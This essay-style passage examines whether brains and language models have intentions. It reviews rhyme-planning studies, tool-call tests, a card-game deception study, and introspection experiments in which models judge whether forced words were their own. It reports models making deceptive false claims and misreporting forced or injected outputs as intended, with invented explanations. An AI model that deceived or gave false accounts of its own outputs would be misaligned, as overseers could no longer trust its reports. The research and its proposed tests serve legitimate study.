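Some researchers doubt that the brain contains discrete intentions. Schurger and Uithol imagine having perfect recordings of every neuron before a grasping movement and searching them for the intention to move. To count as that intention, an event would have to cause the movement and occur whenever people attribute the same intention. Tracing the movement back from the muscles does not lead to such an event, because the causes spread out the further back the search goes. The nerve cells that drive the muscles receive direct connections from at least four areas of the cortex, and these areas receive signals from many others and from one another.

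Schurger and Uithol also cite an experiment on fruit fly larvae, in which researchers activated selected neurons in more than 37,000 animals. Activating the same neurons did not always produce the same behaviour, even in the same larva. Studies of rodents suggest that different patterns of activity can also lead to the same movement. Schurger and Uithol propose that intentions are descriptions people use to make sense of behaviour. In support, they cite findings that people judge whether an action was intentional partly by whether its outcome was good or bad.

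Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, similarly argue that the processes behind actions are too dynamic and context-dependent to fit the concept of an intention, and that using the concept can lead neuroscientists to misinterpret their data. *No Intentions in the Brain* (2019) accepts their argument and approaches the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy.

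These arguments count against the idea that a decoder could find one fixed pattern of activity that is the intention. They are weaker against the claim that people have intentions, because on List's account the same intention can recur with different activity each time. Schurger and Uithol restrict their argument to intentions to act immediately. They leave open whether actions planned for later depend on states that represent intentions, although they prefer not to assume such states if a simpler explanation is available. An AI agent that spends hours on a task is closer to the case of actions planned for later.

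Language models raise a similar problem. Gemma-3-27B carries information about a rhyme through the line break, while most other models appear to get it directly from the first line. If two models kept to the rhyme equally well despite obstacles, a difference in where they stored the information would be an odd reason to say that only one of them was aiming for it.

### Testing for a goal

All these accounts suggest similar experiments. Researchers can block the usual means and see whether the system finds another way to the same result. They can also make the result impossible, or bring it about in advance, and see whether the system stops. To distinguish intended results from side effects, they can guarantee one consequence at a time, as in the card example. A woman who runs every morning knows she is wearing out her shoes. If the shoes lasted forever, she would keep running, and she would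 not look for another way to wear them out.

A system may also fail such a test because it did not detect the change. Someone who has not heard that a shop has closed will still walk there to buy bread. Researchers therefore need to check, perhaps with a probe, that the system has detected the change.

Researchers have blocked the means in the rhyme studies, though they did not describe it as this kind of test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line with "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". The model still rhymed without its planned word, so "rabbit" looks like a means to a rhyme. But when they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model often ended the line with "green", which does not rhyme. The aim of rhyming was not strong enough to make the model reject the inserted word, though the researchers had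 also removed its two best alternatives. None of the rhyme studies described earlier tested whether a model stops working towards a rhyme that someone else has already supplied. A researcher could test this by writing most of the second line, including a rhyme, and seeing whether the model still adds its planned word.

*Therefore I am. I Think* used requests both with and without a suitable tool, and models are much less likely to make a tool call when none is suitable. But the requests themselves differed, so the comparison does not show what happens to a particular predicted call when its purpose disappears. A researcher could test this by taking a request for tomorrow's weather that nearly always leads to a call and adding the forecast to the prompt. If the model was going to call the tool to get the forecast, it should no longer do so. To block the means instead, she could make the tool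 return an error and see whether the model looks for the forecast elsewhere. These tests matter because a model can make a call, and write a reason for it, without pursuing what the user asked for. In the study, steering made Qwen3-4B set the volume after a user asked for a song, which did nothing to get the song played.

The card game in Merrill and Srivastava's study of deception comes closest to what people usually mean by intention, because a false claim about one's cards normally has a purpose. But the researchers did not test what the deception was for. They could do so by placing the cards face up, so that a false claim could fool nobody, or by giving the model cards that win without a false claim. If the model still made as many false claims in both cases, it would probably be following a habit picked up from descriptions of such games. If the claims stopped, and the model found other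 ways to mislead its opponent when the rules forbade false claims, the case for an intention to deceive would be much stronger. The model also needs an honest option in these tests. Some card games force a player who lacks the required card to say something false, so a false claim in those games is very weak evidence of an intention to deceive.

### Asking Claude whether it meant to say a word

Researchers can also ask a model what it intended and test what its answer depends on. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. In each trial, he gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it brought to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

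The models usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then added a direction representing the same word to the activations at the sentence, before the forced word. To find the direction for "bread", he recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the direction made Claude Opus 4.1 call the word an accident less often. The effect was strongest in layers just past the middle of the network. It was clearest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in many of the other models.

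Several checks support the result. Lindsey compared adding the matching word's direction with adding an unrelated word's, to make sure that the effect did not come from just any disturbance to the activations. Adding the matching direction only at the follow-up question had no similar effect, so the concept being active while the model answered was not enough to produce it. The model could also still repeat the sentence, so the added concept had not replaced the text. But the comparison between models used the best layer and strength for each, so it probably overstates how large the effect usually is.

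The experiment suggests that when Opus 4.1 judges whether it meant a word, it uses activations from before the word appeared. Those activations normally carry information about what the model is likely to say next, so they can serve as a record of planned output. A probe alone could not show that the model itself uses this information. But predicting a word can leave the same kind of record as deciding to say it. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism in which part of the network compares the word that appeared with the model's earlier predictions. This mechanism could have developed because noticing unexpected words helps the model predict text, or because it helps the model recognise words that someone else has inserted into its output.

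The model may not have had a record of the word. Adding the direction for "bread" may have changed which words the model associated with the sentence. In that case, "bread" would be a reasonable answer even if the model only worked out what it would have said when it was questioned. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between recalculating an answer and consulting an earlier one.

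When Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own, it also invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it then called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it. Any such explanation had to be wrong, because the word was random and the experimenter had added the concept. The model had not produced the word, so its claim to have meant it was also false. The answer gave this false account even though it depended on a real internal state. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which parts of a model's report about its intentions reflect its activations and which parts it made up. Human reports are open to similar errors, as when a delayed beep made people report a later decision.

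### Replications and objections

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) later found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. They gave the model open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. In some cases they forced the answer to begin with a particular topic, such as haggis. They then asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. In five domains, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

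The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it had stored for a different request, "Describe haggis". The probability that it reported a forced beginning fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains and to 0.16 in the other. Conversely, when the model had chosen its topic freely, swapping in the stored information for a specific topic could make it wrongly report that someone else had begun its answer. This happened in all eight domains tested, though not at every point where the researchers made the swap.

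The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with information stored at the request only when it has to give a verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this information the model's intent, but their result has a simpler possible explanation. The swapped-in activations came from a request that named haggis, so an answer about pizza could look wrong simply because it did not match that request. A better test would swap activations between two requests that name no food but usually lead to answers about different foods.

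A version of the test with pictures had a different result. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, showed Gemma-3-27B a picture, filled in a name for its main object and asked whether the model had intended that answer. The model accepted correct names in 97% of trials and rejected wrong ones in 99%. When the researchers added the wrong object's direction to the activations beforehand, the model still accepted the wrong name in at most 1.3% of trials. It seems to have judged the answer mainly by whether it fitted the picture. This is compatible with the Claude result, because that test used the word a sentence brings to mind, which has no correct answer to check against. But it shows that a model can answer a question about its intentions well without using any record of them.

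In a companion experiment, Lindsey told models that he might add a "thought" to their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the added concept about 20% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could succeed by detecting that something is unusual, without representing its own states. They added trials in which the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported these concepts as added thoughts too. The researchers could not test Opus 4.1, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations.

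Their objection also applies to the forced words. A model could call "bread" an accident because the word was surprising, and accept it when the added direction made it less surprising. Asvin G. and Lindsey have some evidence against this. They identified activations in Llama that track how surprising the latest word is. When they restricted the effect of their swap to those activations, the model's verdict did not change, and when they excluded those activations, the swap still had its full effect. Surprise as they measured it therefore does not explain their result, though Claude may work differently.

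Models also make up much of what they report about added thoughts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the companion experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Across layers, Qwen3-235B reported an added thought in up to 54% of usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying it, and then guess. A model might similarly detect a mismatch between a word and its own earlier activations, and then make up the rest of its account.

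There is also new evidence that the detection is real. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Godet in which a model detected added concepts better than chance on a task that did not require a yes-or-no answer. This matters because adding a concept might simply make a model more inclined to say yes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a concept only while Qwen-32B processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed it before asking the question. The addition still affected the probabilities of the model's possible answers, as it did in two larger models.

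Outside these experiments, a model's claims about what it meant are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models claimed, overall, about a quarter of their forced responses as intended. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some models are more likely to claim work as their own if it succeeded.

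### Is the right organisation enough?

Even if a model passed every test in the card game, philosophers would still disagree about whether it intended to deceive. To pass, the model would have to make false claims only when they could work, find other ways to mislead its opponent when the rules forbade false claims, and give up an easy point that would expose its plan.

Those who think the right organisation is enough for intention would say that it did. Dennett pointed out that people, too, consist entirely of cells that understand nothing, so a network's only multiplying and adding numbers does not by itself rule out intentions. List adds that describing a system's algorithm doesn't make it wrong to describe the system in terms of goals, just as describing someone's neurons doesn't make it wrong to say that she voted for a party because of its policies. He also answers the objection that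 language models only produce statistically likely text by arguing that good prediction may require accurate representations of the world, which could play the role of beliefs even though training rewarded only the prediction. This is a better argument for beliefs than for intentions, because a system could represent the world accurately without being settled on doing anything.

One reply is that intending requires understanding. A model may have learned that players with weak hands often make false claims, without understanding that the claim gives the opponent a false belief. Researchers can test part of this by varying what the opponent knows. If the opponent has seen the card and the model still claims to hold a different one, it does not seem to understand what the claim is for. Some critics think that understanding is more than responding correctly, so they would not accept even a perfect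 score on such tests as proof, and further experiments of this kind cannot resolve that disagreement.

Others think that having intentions requires consciousness. According to List, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders accept that artificial systems can be agents but hold that mental states and free will require special internal states that such systems lack. Mele's drivers, who signal before a turn without being aware of any intention to do so, show at most that a particular intention need not be conscious. Since the drivers themselves are conscious, someone could still hold that only conscious beings have intentions. Anyone who holds this view needs a theory of consciousness to say whether the card player's plan is an intention.

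A third requirement is stable goals. Language models can respond inconsistently to different wordings of the same request, and in Kortukov's study even a model's own first few words affected how likely it was to comply. This makes it hard to identify a goal the model had before it began to write. But people also form intentions on a whim and drop them an hour later. An aim probably only has to last for one round of cards to count as an intention to deceive in that round. A claim that a model generally intends to deceive people would need evidence from many situations.

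It may also be unclear whose intention it is. Asvin G. and Lindsey discuss the view that a language model is a simulator that can produce the words of any character, including the helpful assistant. On this view, the model's false claim might belong to a character it is writing, just as a novelist who writes a liar's lines does not intend to deceive the other characters. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that later training changes this relationship. Models with such training are much more certain of the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, especially in the assistant's role. The version of Llama-3.1-70B without this training showed no such difference. This is evidence that the trained models treat their own text differently, but it does not show that they keep the same aims across roles. To test that, researchers could have the same model play the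 round as several characters and see which aims it keeps.
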